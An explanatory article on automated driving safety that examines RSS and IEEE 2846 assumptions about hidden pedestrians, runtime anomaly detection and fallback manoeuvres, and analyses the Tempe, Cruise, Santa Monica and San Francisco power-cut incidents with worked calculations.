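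The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that regulators should set the values, because these values determine what any driver may assume about others.

### What RSS allows when the view is blocked

Under RSS, a car must behave as if any hidden position might contain somebody moving at any speed, except in situations defined as unreasonable, such as a hidden vehicle approaching a junction at an absurd speed. Without that exception, a car could never pull out past a building that blocks its view, because a fast enough vehicle could always be coming.

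Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply the same exception to a child behind a parked car. The planner "can assume that the occluded pedestrian will not perform a cut-in", meaning that she will not run out. If she does, the car must respond as soon as she becomes visible, but it does not have to slow down before then.

This version of the fourth rule is surprisingly weak because RSS holds a road user responsible for a crash only if it failed to make the proper response. In another of the paper's examples, a pedestrian waits at a crossing with a red light. The car may approach at normal speed, and it is not responsible if she steps out too late for it to stop.

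A planner that minimises expected harm would weigh the risk to somebody who might step out against the drawbacks of slowing down. Near a school, it might slow down even where RSS does not require it. RSS does not measure injury, so a car can follow all of its rules and still hit a child at a speed it could easily have avoided.

The model allows for more caution, because the maximum speed it assumes for hidden road users can vary with the location, the priority rules and other conditions. A regulator could require planners to assume that a hidden child may run out near a school at drop-off time, but that a child behind a barrier on a fast road will stay there. Under the theorem, the car would then have to drive much more slowly on the school street.

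### "Reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, and cars that freeze

IEEE, an engineering organisation that publishes technical standards, considered which assumptions are acceptable. According to *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023), the effort began with a working group to which Intel, Mobileye's owner, planned to contribute RSS as a starting point. The resulting IEEE Standard 2846-2022 specifies a minimum set of "reasonably foreseeable" assumptions about how other road users move, which any safety model for an ADS must take into account.

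Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, show how a designer can apply the method. They define a driving scenario, identify the relevant quantities (such as speed and acceleration), decide which of these matter for safety, and set limits on what another road user may reasonably do. They took the numbers from uniD, a dataset of recorded traffic.

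Measured limits on pedestrian speed are better than guesses, but the designer still has to choose which limit to use. Using the fastest pedestrian in the data slows the car everywhere because of one sprinter, while using the speed that 99% of pedestrians stay below leaves out one in a hundred. The recordings also have to suit the place where the car will drive. The uniD recordings, for example, come from a university campus, where few pedestrians are young children.

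The standard, "Assumptions in Safety-Related Models for Automated Driving Systems", leaves several questions open. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) points out that it relies on regulators or manufacturers for further refinement and does not explain how the operational design domain should affect the assumptions, which matters on a school street at 8:30 in the morning. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) adds that the standard contains no procedure for checking conformity and does not specify how the car itself should behave. The standard also does not guarantee that two conforming cars will be safe around each other.

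*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) compares IEEE 2846 with two older standards. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a failed brake controller. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate. If a car passes a hidden child too quickly with all its parts in order, the problem is of this second kind, and the assumptions in IEEE 2846 are one possible cause.

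The usual objection to cautious assumptions is that a car would freeze, because no trajectory would be safe against everything that could be behind every obstacle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a milder version of this objection about motorways. At 30 m/s with braking of 10 m/s², a car needs 45 metres to stop, so a driver who feared a stationary vehicle just ahead of the car in front would have to stay at least that far back. Drivers commonly follow more closely than that. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also warn that overly defensive driving confuses other people and blocks traffic.

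Unnecessary stops can also cause crashes. In August 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped suddenly in a Denver street, and three human-driven vehicles behind it crashed, according to a CBS News report summarised in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler* (Maxwell, 2026). Police cited one of the human drivers for following too closely and did not blame the Waymo car. The summary gives no reason for the stop, so the crash is evidence only about the danger of sudden braking.

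The objection is strong against assuming the worst everywhere, but much weaker against slowing in a few places where people are likely to emerge. A car that drops from 25 to 15 mph for 100 metres outside a school loses about six seconds, plus a little for braking and accelerating. It also slows gradually, so drivers behind it have time to react.

### The Santa Monica collision

A collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 shows how much can depend on such a choice. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, a driverless Waymo car, a 2024 Jaguar I-Pace, had just dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of an elementary school. At about 8:30 a.m., with nobody on board, it turned left onto 24th Street and headed north. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

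Five vehicles were queuing for the stop sign in the opposite lane. A 9-year-old girl got out of the right rear door of the fifth and crossed quickly between that vehicle and a Chevrolet Suburban stopped ahead of it. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front-right headlight.

The girl fell, then walked to the kerb. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately, and a remote assistance worker called 911. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

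The collision happened in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone. Santa Monica police said the student had crossed outside an available crosswalk and away from an on-duty crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

The NTSB's account gives no impact speed. The only figure comes from the company, in Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), which states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. (Waymo also claims that an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph, which The Robot Report called difficult to verify because the company had not released video.)

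If Waymo's figures are right, braking removed about seven-eighths of the car's kinetic energy. They also allow an estimate of the speed from which it would have stopped in time. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over the same distance, whatever the starting speed. The car's braking took off 17² − 6² = 253, in mph squared, so a car that started braking at the same point could have shed any speed up to:

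√253 ≈ 15.9 mph

A car only 1.1 mph slower would therefore have stopped just short of the girl. This assumes constant deceleration and the same braking and contact points, and it treats Waymo's rounded speeds as exact. If the true starting speed was 0.5 mph higher or lower, the speed from which the car could have stopped in time changes by about the same amount.

Other simplifications make 15.9 mph too low, if anything. Waymo put the impact speed at "under" 6 mph, and an impact at 4 mph would raise the threshold to 16.5 mph. A slower car would also have travelled less distance during its reaction time, leaving it more room to brake. The girl came from the car's left and its right side hit her, so she had already crossed most of its width, and a car that arrived slightly later might have missed her without stopping.

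The car was close to avoiding contact, and would have done so had it chosen a slightly lower speed before she appeared. But 15.9 mph is not a safe speed in general. On the assumptions in the table, a car at 15 mph would still have hit her at about 9 mph if she had appeared only 4 metres ahead.

### Did the car show "appropriate caution"?

NHTSA opened an investigation five days later. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) states that the agency will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the drop-off hour and the young pedestrians. The agency noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the area. It also expects to look at how the ADS is meant to behave in and around school zones, including whether it keeps to posted speed limits.

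NHTSA said the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB, which had video from the school and the car, later described a queue of vehicles at a stop sign. In both accounts, vehicles were stopped near a school at drop-off time, and the car could have detected them well before it could detect the girl.

The car was travelling at 17 mph, 8 mph below the limit. That deserves some credit if the planner chose the speed because of the queue and the school, although it was still slightly too fast. But the car had turned a corner only about five vehicle lengths back, so it may still have been accelerating towards 25 mph when the girl appeared, in which case its low speed was luck. The planner's target speed would show which explanation is right, and the car's logs may contain it.

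The danger of children stepping out continued past the sign where the nearby 15-mph limit ended. Holding 15 mph for another 40 feet would have delayed the car by about a fifth of a second and, by the estimate above, prevented the collision. This is a good reason to design planners that slow down according to how likely hidden children are and treat the posted limit only as a maximum. It is a weaker criticism of this particular car, because the exact place where a child would step out was known only afterwards.

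NHTSA later asked Waymo how it maps school zones and determines their speed limits, how often each car had driven through one, and how the cars detect children and groups of children. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply, so outsiders cannot tell what the car's instructions for that street were.

Neither agency appears to have reached a conclusion. The NTSB's preliminary account, released on 3 March 2026, does not determine a probable cause. The Straits Times mentioned the Santa Monica investigation in its November coverage of NHTSA's new school-bus query but did not report an outcome.

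### A disputed near miss in Noe Valley

In late August 2026, a two-year-old fell in plain view of a Waymo car while crossing a street with her father in San Francisco's Noe Valley. The car was moving off from a stop sign. The father told reporters that he rushed forward with her pushchair to put himself between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet away, and that she could easily have been killed. According to Maxwell, Waymo disputes this and says that its sensors had detected both of them and that the car had already stopped before he pushed the pushchair in front of it.

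Thirteen feet is about 4 metres. On the assumptions used earlier, a car can stop in that distance from 13 mph, and one just leaving a stop sign would probably have been moving more slowly. Waymo's account is therefore physically plausible. The car's log could confirm or refute it by showing whether braking began before the father moved.

The father could not see that log. He told reporters that the car had signalled that it was yielding to pedestrians, but he did not wait to see whether it would stop. IEEE 2846 covers what a car may assume about people, and *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* proposes that engineers also specify what people may reasonably expect from the car. A parent at a crossing could then expect the car to brake early and visibly enough that nobody feels the need to step in front of it.

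## Noticing that a situation is not understood, and choosing a fallback

Slowing beside a parked van works because the planner has a record of which areas its sensors cannot see. An ADS can also be wrong about something in plain view, and then its list of objects may look normal. To handle such errors, it needs a signal that its description of the scene is unreliable, and a response that won't make things worse if the signal is false.

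### Signs of confusion

Engineers call a scene out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data a model was trained on, so the model's outputs may be unreliable. One way to detect this is to train several networks on the same recordings, each from a different random starting point, and compare their outputs. The training data constrains the networks to give similar outputs for familiar scenes, but their outputs tend to differ more for unfamiliar ones, and the software can measure that difference. The method fails when all the networks make the same error. If the recordings included no roadworks, for example, every network may classify a coned-off lane as open.

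Other methods measure how closely a scene resembles earlier ones. A network can learn to compress and rebuild camera images, and an unusually poor copy suggests that the image is unfamiliar. But the network may also make a poor copy of a familiar wet hedge because it is full of fine detail, or a good copy of an unfamiliar sight, such as a white trailer lying across the road, because it is plain. Feature-distance methods instead compare a network's internal summary of the scene, which is a long list of numbers, with summaries stored from earlier drives.

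Two other clues are available during normal driving and take less computation. The ADS can check each of its predictions half a second later, and if a pedestrian is not where it predicted, or is no longer detected at all, that suggests it has misunderstood the situation. The sensors can also contradict each other. For example, the lidar might detect the winch cable where the camera network detects only empty tarmac. However, steam from a manhole can produce the same conflict, and driving through steam is usually harmless.

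All these methods can miss a scene in which ordinary objects are arranged oddly, such as a lorry carrying traffic lights. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a monitor for such cases. It gives a language model a list of the objects in view and prompts it to reason step by step about which could confuse the driving software. In tests on a driving system and a robot that handles objects, the model's judgements generally agreed with human reasoning.

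*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) later tested several language models on real driving scenes and reported qualitative findings. Every scene was already known to be an anomaly, so the test can show whether a model recognises anomalies, but not how often it would raise a false alarm on an ordinary street.

### One detector, step by step

Large language models are also slow. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, deal with this by pairing a fast detector with a slow one. Before the car drives:

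1. Engineers collect observations from drives that went well. A small language model turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that scenes with similar meanings have similar lists.
2. They give each stored embedding an anomaly score, based on its similarity to the closest of the others.
3. They set a threshold τ so that a chosen share α of these ordinary scores, say 95%, falls at or below it.

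In its simplest version, the score of a new embedding e is:

s(e) = −max over i of (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the new scene and stored scene i, and it equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. If the closest stored scene has a similarity of 0.97, the score is −0.97, which is below a threshold of −0.90, so the new scene passes. If the closest stored scene has a similarity of only 0.82, the score is −0.82, which is above the threshold and triggers an alarm.

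While the car drives:

4. The fast detector scores each new observation. If the score is at or below τ, the car carries on.
5. If the score is higher, a larger language model receives a description of the scene and a list of possible fallbacks. Until it answers, the planner follows a path from which the car can still either continue or reach any of the fallbacks.
6. The larger model replies that the anomaly is harmless or picks a fallback, and the car acts on the reply.

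Step 5 can require the car to slow a little straight away so that its fallback stays available. Suppose the fallback is a lay-by 60 metres ahead, the larger model needs up to 3 seconds, and the car brakes gently at 2 m/s². At 25 mph, the car would travel 34 metres while waiting and another 31 metres while stopping, so it would overshoot the lay-by. At 22 mph, it would need 54 metres in total and could still stop there.

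The fast detector ran 20 times a second on a small onboard computer. Sinha and colleagues report that this was 357 times as fast as querying GPT-4 over the internet, which implies that each GPT-4 answer took about 18 seconds, long enough for a car at 25 mph to travel about 200 metres. They also found that the detector spotted anomalies better than GPT-4 did when reasoning step by step. They tested the whole system on drones and on simulated versions of real self-driving failures.

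Choosing α sets the false-alarm rate at roughly 1 − α, as long as the new drives resemble the old ones. At 20 checks a second, an α of 95% would give one false alarm per second on average. Raising it to 99.9% would cut that to one every 50 seconds, though in practice the alarms would come in bursts because neighbouring frames look alike. α does not determine the detection rate, which engineers can measure only on strange scenes they have already collected. Raising α always risks missing more strange scenes.

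### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in late 2025, and each mile counts as one test. In this invented example, the ADS seriously misunderstands something in one mile out of 10,000. A detector catches 90% of those miles and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary ones.

| | Misunderstood miles | Ordinary miles |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 180 | 19,998 |
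| No alarm | 20 | 1,979,802 |
| Total | 200 | 1,999,800 |

The probability that an alarm is genuine is:

180 / (180 + 19,998) ≈ 0.9%

Only about one alarm in 112 is real, even though the detector sounds accurate. Catching every misunderstood mile would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 8%. A slower second check also helps. If it dismisses 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, 162 real and about 1,000 false alarms remain, so about one in seven is real. However, the two checks together miss 38 misunderstood miles, compared with 20 for the first check alone.

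These odds limit what the car should do when an alarm sounds. If p is the probability that the alarm is genuine, B the benefit of responding to a genuine one and C the cost of responding to a false one, a response is worthwhile when:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

At the first stage, B has to be at least 111 times C. Easing off the accelerator for three seconds causes so little disruption that it easily meets this requirement. An emergency stop in fast traffic may not, because it could cause a rear-end collision. A first alarm should therefore trigger a mild response that keeps the stronger ones available, and the car should move on to those as the evidence builds.

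### Slowing, braking, swerving, stopping, pulling over and asking

| Response | When it suits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The scene ahead is unclear but still some way off | The danger does not shrink with speed |
| Brake hard in lane | Something solid or possibly human is in the path | A false alarm causes a rear-end collision |
| Swerve | The car is too close to stop and the space beside it is clear | The space is not clear, or the person moves into it |
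| Stop and wait | The way is blocked, or the car has hit something | The car blocks traffic or stands somewhere dangerous |
| Pull over | The trip cannot continue and the kerbside is clear | The car moves over or into something it has missed |
| Ask a remote worker | The car is stopped or nearly so, and the question can wait | The answer comes late or never |

The choice between braking and swerving depends partly on speed. Braking at b stops a car in v²/(2b). Moving sideways by a distance w at a lateral acceleration a takes √(2w/a) seconds, during which the car travels v√(2w/a). Take braking of 7 m/s², and a hard swerve of 2 metres at 5 m/s²:

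| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to swerve 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 6 m | 8 m |
| 28 mph | 11 m | 11 m |
| 45 mph | 29 m | 18 m |

On these figures, which leave out reaction time, a car on a 20-mph street gains nothing by swerving, while at 45 mph swerving can avoid a collision that braking can't.

When an ADS does not understand a situation, there is still a strong reason to brake. The decision to brake depends only on something being ahead, and braking makes a collision less severe even if it doesn't prevent it. Swerving also depends on estimates that the neighbouring space is empty and that the person ahead won't move into it. If the alarm means that the car's picture of the scene is unreliable, those estimates are unreliable too.

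### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber, the ride-hailing company, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did in the last few seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path |
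|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
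| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors followed Herzberg for 5.6 seconds, but the software never predicted that she would keep walking across the road. Each time the software relabelled her, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new, stationary object. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software assigned her a typical goal for that kind of object, which for a vehicle or a bicycle was to travel along the lane.

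The NTSB states that the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians, and the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks. It could still have predicted a crossing from a pedestrian's measured movement if the label had stayed the same. Discarding the movement history when the label changed was therefore probably the more damaging fault, because it would have caused trouble with any object that was hard to label.

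The software could also have treated the changing labels as a sign of confusion. By 2.7 seconds before impact, the label had been changing for about a second. The car was roughly 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres, even under Uber's limits on how hard it could brake. With a rule to brake for any nearby object whose label kept changing, the car would have had just enough room to stop. A rule to ease off at the first few changes would have given it some more.

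At 1.5 seconds, the planner chose to steer round Herzberg on the right. She was walking from left to right, so the car would have steered the same way she was going. The plan made sense only if she was standing still, and 0.3 seconds later it was no longer possible.

The software then detected an emergency but, by design, took no action for one second. Uber called this delay "action suppression". It gave the system time to verify the hazard or the human operator time to take over, but the system did not warn the operator during that second. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres.

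That worry is reasonable given the base rates, but the delay was a poor way to address it. The car could have braked lightly during the second it spent checking. After that second, the design let the car brake as hard as permitted only if doing so would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, as it did before hitting Herzberg at 39 mph, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

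Removing the delay alone would not have reduced the impact speed much. Uber had capped braking at 7 m/s² and the rate at which it could increase at 5 m/s³, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the full permitted force, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. Braking at once within those limits would have cut the impact speed to about 35 mph. Without the cap on the rate of increase, and ignoring any lag in the brakes, it would have been about 18 mph. The larger failure came earlier, when the software had detected something but kept changing its label for four seconds.

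The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which was switched off while Uber's system was driving. The two companies said the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk with its braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are the best that Volvo's system could have achieved.

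Uber's fallback was the human operator, who had been looking down towards her phone for most of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. An attentive operator would probably have had time to react. But she had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the agency described her long distraction as a typical effect of complacency about automation.

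Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to apply the maximum permitted braking even when a collision is certain. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, but this is the company's own result on a crash its engineers already knew about.

### The pull-over in San Francisco, 2023

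Five years later, a car's fallback injured somebody. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who had stopped in a crosswalk, throwing her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. As its fallback, it then moved off again, and it dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

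The other car hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The Cruise software was tracking both of them, and its predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision. But it compared each path only with the Cruise car's own route, not with the other path. After the first impact, it tracked her only intermittently. She landed about 21 feet ahead of the Cruise car, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The car sent a braking command half a second after she landed and hit her at 18.6 mph.

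The car's response depended on how the ADS classified the impact. It was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay put after hitting a person head-on, but pull over out of traffic after a less severe collision at the side. The software classified the impact by where the object had been just before contact. At that moment the woman was so close that the car's body hid all but one raised leg from the lidar. The software placed her at the side and chose to pull over.

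The car's map was also wrong about the edge of the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, which would have satisfied the requirement for pulling over, but it moved off to look for a better place and reached 7.7 mph. If either the impact location or the map had been right, it would probably have stayed where it was.

Exponent found that the unstable labels did not contribute to the dragging, because Cruise's collision software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. This design would have removed one of the weaknesses that mattered in Tempe, but it did not protect against a mistaken position.

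The car finally stopped because its wheels were not turning as expected. The woman's body resisted its movement, one wheel spun, and the mismatch between the wheels put the ADS into a degraded state that ended the manoeuvre. The failure of this very simple prediction was enough to stop the car without it recognising a person. If the mismatch had not stopped it, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

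Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that because the car lost track of a pedestrian straight after a nearby impact, it should not have moved without human approval. The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second. Remote workers connected within five seconds and could see that it was already pulling over, but they could have approved or refused the manoeuvre only if the car had waited.

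Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, also disputes how inevitable the first contact was. Exponent concluded that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the collision in the next lane. But by Exponent's own calculation, a braking command as late as 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact, and the car could have reacted to the first collision as much as two seconds sooner. If it had waited until she landed, it would have had to respond instantly, so the better criticism is that it ignored the earlier warning.

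### No fallback is safe in every state

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car was meant to reduce risk and disruption after a collision, often by pulling over. This is sensible after a minor scrape, because a car stopped in a live lane endangers everyone behind it. Cruise changed its collision software and said that the updated car would have stayed still on 2 October.

Staying still isn't always right either. A car that is on a railway crossing or blocking a fire engine has to move. After the Cruise car's final stop, one of its tyres was resting on the woman's leg.

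Every fallback depends on the car's estimate of its surroundings, but the car uses a fallback when that estimate may be wrong. Engineers can't solve this problem by designating one manoeuvre as safe. Koopman notes that, under the SAE standard, even a minimal risk condition need not have the lowest risk in any objective sense.

The more useful approach is to ask what must be true for each fallback to be safe, and how well the car can check it. Pulling over requires clear space under, beside and ahead of the car, and after an impact the sensors are bad at checking the space underneath. So after contact with anything that might be human, staying put until a person has looked is a sound default, unless the car has clear evidence that staying is more dangerous.

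Fallbacks also need separate testing, because they run rarely and start from awkward positions. *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024) describes an empty Waymo car that hit a pole in Phoenix while pulling over. The post suggests that the car would probably have driven down the middle of the same alley without trouble. Cruise estimated that the fault in its own cars could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven just over five million miles, so ordinary driving probably would not have exposed the fault in time.

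### Flooded roads

A milder response, such as slowing down, can also fail. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio slowed for a flooded section of road but still drove into the standing water, and Waymo's flood recall followed (The Next Web, 2026). The road had a 40-mph limit, according to NHTSA.

Most wet patches are harmless, and an unnecessary stop on a fast road could cause a crash, so there is reason to slow down rather than stop. But slowing helps only with dangers that are smaller at lower speeds. A slower car hits a pedestrian less hard and has more time to identify a strange object. Deep water can carry away a car that enters it at 10 mph, and each metre forward makes turning back harder. The right response was to slow early enough to stop short of the water, and to enter only if the car could establish that the water was shallow.

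NHTSA's public form doesn't give the cause, so outsiders can't tell whether the planner misjudged the water's depth, penalised stopping too heavily or had no suitable manoeuvre. On the day of the incident, Waymo applied interim weather limits and map changes to all 3,791 recalled systems. These kept the cars away from flooded roads, so the planner didn't have to choose how to handle them.

Avoiding an area is a good fallback when the hazard is forecast, but it doesn't help with a burst water main on a dry day or cones placed across a freeway lane an hour earlier.

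### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's cars had made the opposite error four months earlier. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and switched off traffic lights across the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

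Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that the cars sometimes also asked a remote worker for confirmation. On one day, the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park.

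The base-rate example treated alarms as independent, and in a power cut they are not. The same surprise reaches every car at once. An invented fleet shows how abruptly remote assistance can become overloaded:

- 800 cars each reach a dark signal every two minutes and ask for help at 5% of them, which makes 20 requests a minute.
- Eight workers take 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 16 a minute.
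- Waiting cars make no new requests, so the backlog grows until only 640 cars are moving.

At that point 160 cars are stuck, and each waits about ten minutes. If the cars requested help at 4% of signals, the workers could just keep up. At 10%, 480 cars would be stuck. On a normal day, with one request per car every four hours, the same eight workers would be busy only about a fifth of the time, so the team would appear large enough.

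It would be worse in a real city, because a stopped car delays the ones behind it. According to an article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is hard if the system handles each request separately.

Waymo responded by sending its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It described the confirmation checks as a precaution from early deployment that it was now adapting to a larger fleet. The change should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check from some crossings. To judge whether the shorter queue justifies losing that check, outsiders would need to know how often the workers had overruled the car. Waymo's account doesn't include that figure, the length of the delays or the number of staff.

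Making the cars generally bolder or more cautious would not fix both of Waymo's failures. A fleet that stopped more readily would have stayed out of the flood but blocked more junctions in the power cut. Deep water is too dangerous to enter, but a car can cross a dark junction at manageable risk if it stops, checks and then proceeds slowly.

### What a remote worker can and cannot do

Delay rules out remote assistance in most emergencies. In the five seconds it took Cruise's staff to connect, a car at 25 mph would have travelled 56 metres. A remote worker can help when a car has stopped because its software cannot determine whether a police officer is waving it through. If a child runs into the road, no remote worker can respond in time, so the ADS has to respond without help.

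The connection can also fail when the car most needs it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco power cut disrupted mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights, and warns about cars losing contact with their remote staff. This problem is separate from the backlog in Waymo's explanation. Hiring more workers would shorten a backlog, but a car without a signal would still need a fallback it can complete on its own.

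Even a worker who saw what happened may not be able to pass it on. Koopman concludes that Cruise's remote contractors in Arizona seem to have known almost immediately that the car had dragged the woman. The company's crisis team in San Francisco had to work it out early the next morning. Quinn Emanuel, working from interviews and documents, could not confirm what the contractors had understood that night, and some contractors declined to speak or did not reply.

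After the power cut, Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. A convincing test would switch off the traffic lights, cut the mobile network for part of the fleet, flood the remote workers with requests and close some roads with debris, all at the same time. It would then measure how many cars blocked a route that a fire engine needed, and how long each took to clear it.

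## Writing harm into the planner's cost function

Sometimes an automated driving system (ADS) perceives a scene correctly, but every possible trajectory still puts somebody at risk. Injury affects the choice of trajectory only if developers write it into the cost function as a number.

In a hypothetical case, a child runs into the road from the right while a cyclist rides on the left. If the car brakes in its lane, it has a 40% chance of hitting the child at low speed. If it swerves left, it will probably miss her, but it has a 5% chance of hitting the cyclist much harder.

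Geisslinger and colleagues built an algorithm that turns a choice like this into a calculation, and its formulas and code are public. Geisslinger's later doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), explains many of the steps in more detail.

### Generating trajectories and estimating collisions

Each planning cycle starts from a navigation route, a line along the road with no speeds attached. The software picks several sideways distances from that line and several target speeds, then joins the car's current state to each combination with a smooth curve. Five distances and seven speeds, for example, would give 35 trajectories, including braking in the lane and swerving left.

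Each trajectory covers two seconds. In Geisslinger's preliminary experiments, longer trajectories took more computing time but did not significantly improve the driving. A car braking at 7 m/s² can stop from 30 mph within two seconds, but from 45 mph it needs almost three. On a fast road, the planner therefore compares only the first part of each emergency stop.

To estimate the chance of a collision, the software starts with a bell-shaped forecast of each road user's position. It then adds bell curves for the road user's front and rear, so that a bus takes up more room than a bicycle.

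The result accounts for uncertainty about what other people will do, but not for mistakes in detecting or locating them, or for any difference between the planned path and the one the car drives. A single bell curve also fits badly when somebody might do one of two things. If a child will either stop at the kerb or run right across, the curve can be centred between the two, where she is unlikely to be.

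The software multiplies probability by harm at each moment and keeps the highest value as that person's risk:

R = max over time of p(t) × H(t)

Adding up the risk at each moment would count the same possible collision more than once. Taking the highest value avoids this, but it ignores any separate, later chance of hitting the same person.

### Estimating injury from crash data

The harm estimate begins with the change of speed that a collision forces on each party:

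Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m and v are the masses and speeds of the two parties, A and B, and α is the angle between their directions of travel. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 20 mph hits a stationary 30 kg child, the child's speed changes by 19.6 mph and the car's by only 0.4 mph, so the child suffers nearly all of the harm.

An S-shaped curve then converts the change of speed into a harm value between 0 and 1:

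H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The researchers fitted the coefficients to US crash records from NHTSA's Crash Report Sampling System. They made one curve for people inside vehicles and another for unprotected people, such as pedestrians and cyclists. For people in vehicles, c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit.

The curve gives the probability that a crash causes an injury rated 3 (serious) or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, so a harm of 0.5 means a 50% chance of a serious or worse injury if the collision happens. In the invented case, suppose the harm is 0.10 for the child if the braking car hits her and 0.50 for the cyclist if the swerving car hits him. Braking then gives her a risk of 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.040, and swerving gives him a risk of 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025.

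As a measure of severity, this probability does not clearly distinguish death from an injury that heals. A crash that is sure to break somebody's thigh and one that is sure to kill them both score close to 1.

The crash records also introduce errors. In the raw data, an impact on the driver's side looks worse than the same impact on the passenger's, only because the driver's seat is always occupied and the passenger's often isn't. Without a correction, the planner would have learned to favour hitting other cars on the passenger's side. The researchers removed this bias by making the impact areas symmetrical. They could not correct for how many people are in the other car or where they sit, because the ADS doesn't have that information.

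The formula also covers only the impact. When the Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a woman about 20 feet, it never went faster than 7.7 mph. A harm model based on change of speed would have rated that manoeuvre as fairly mild.

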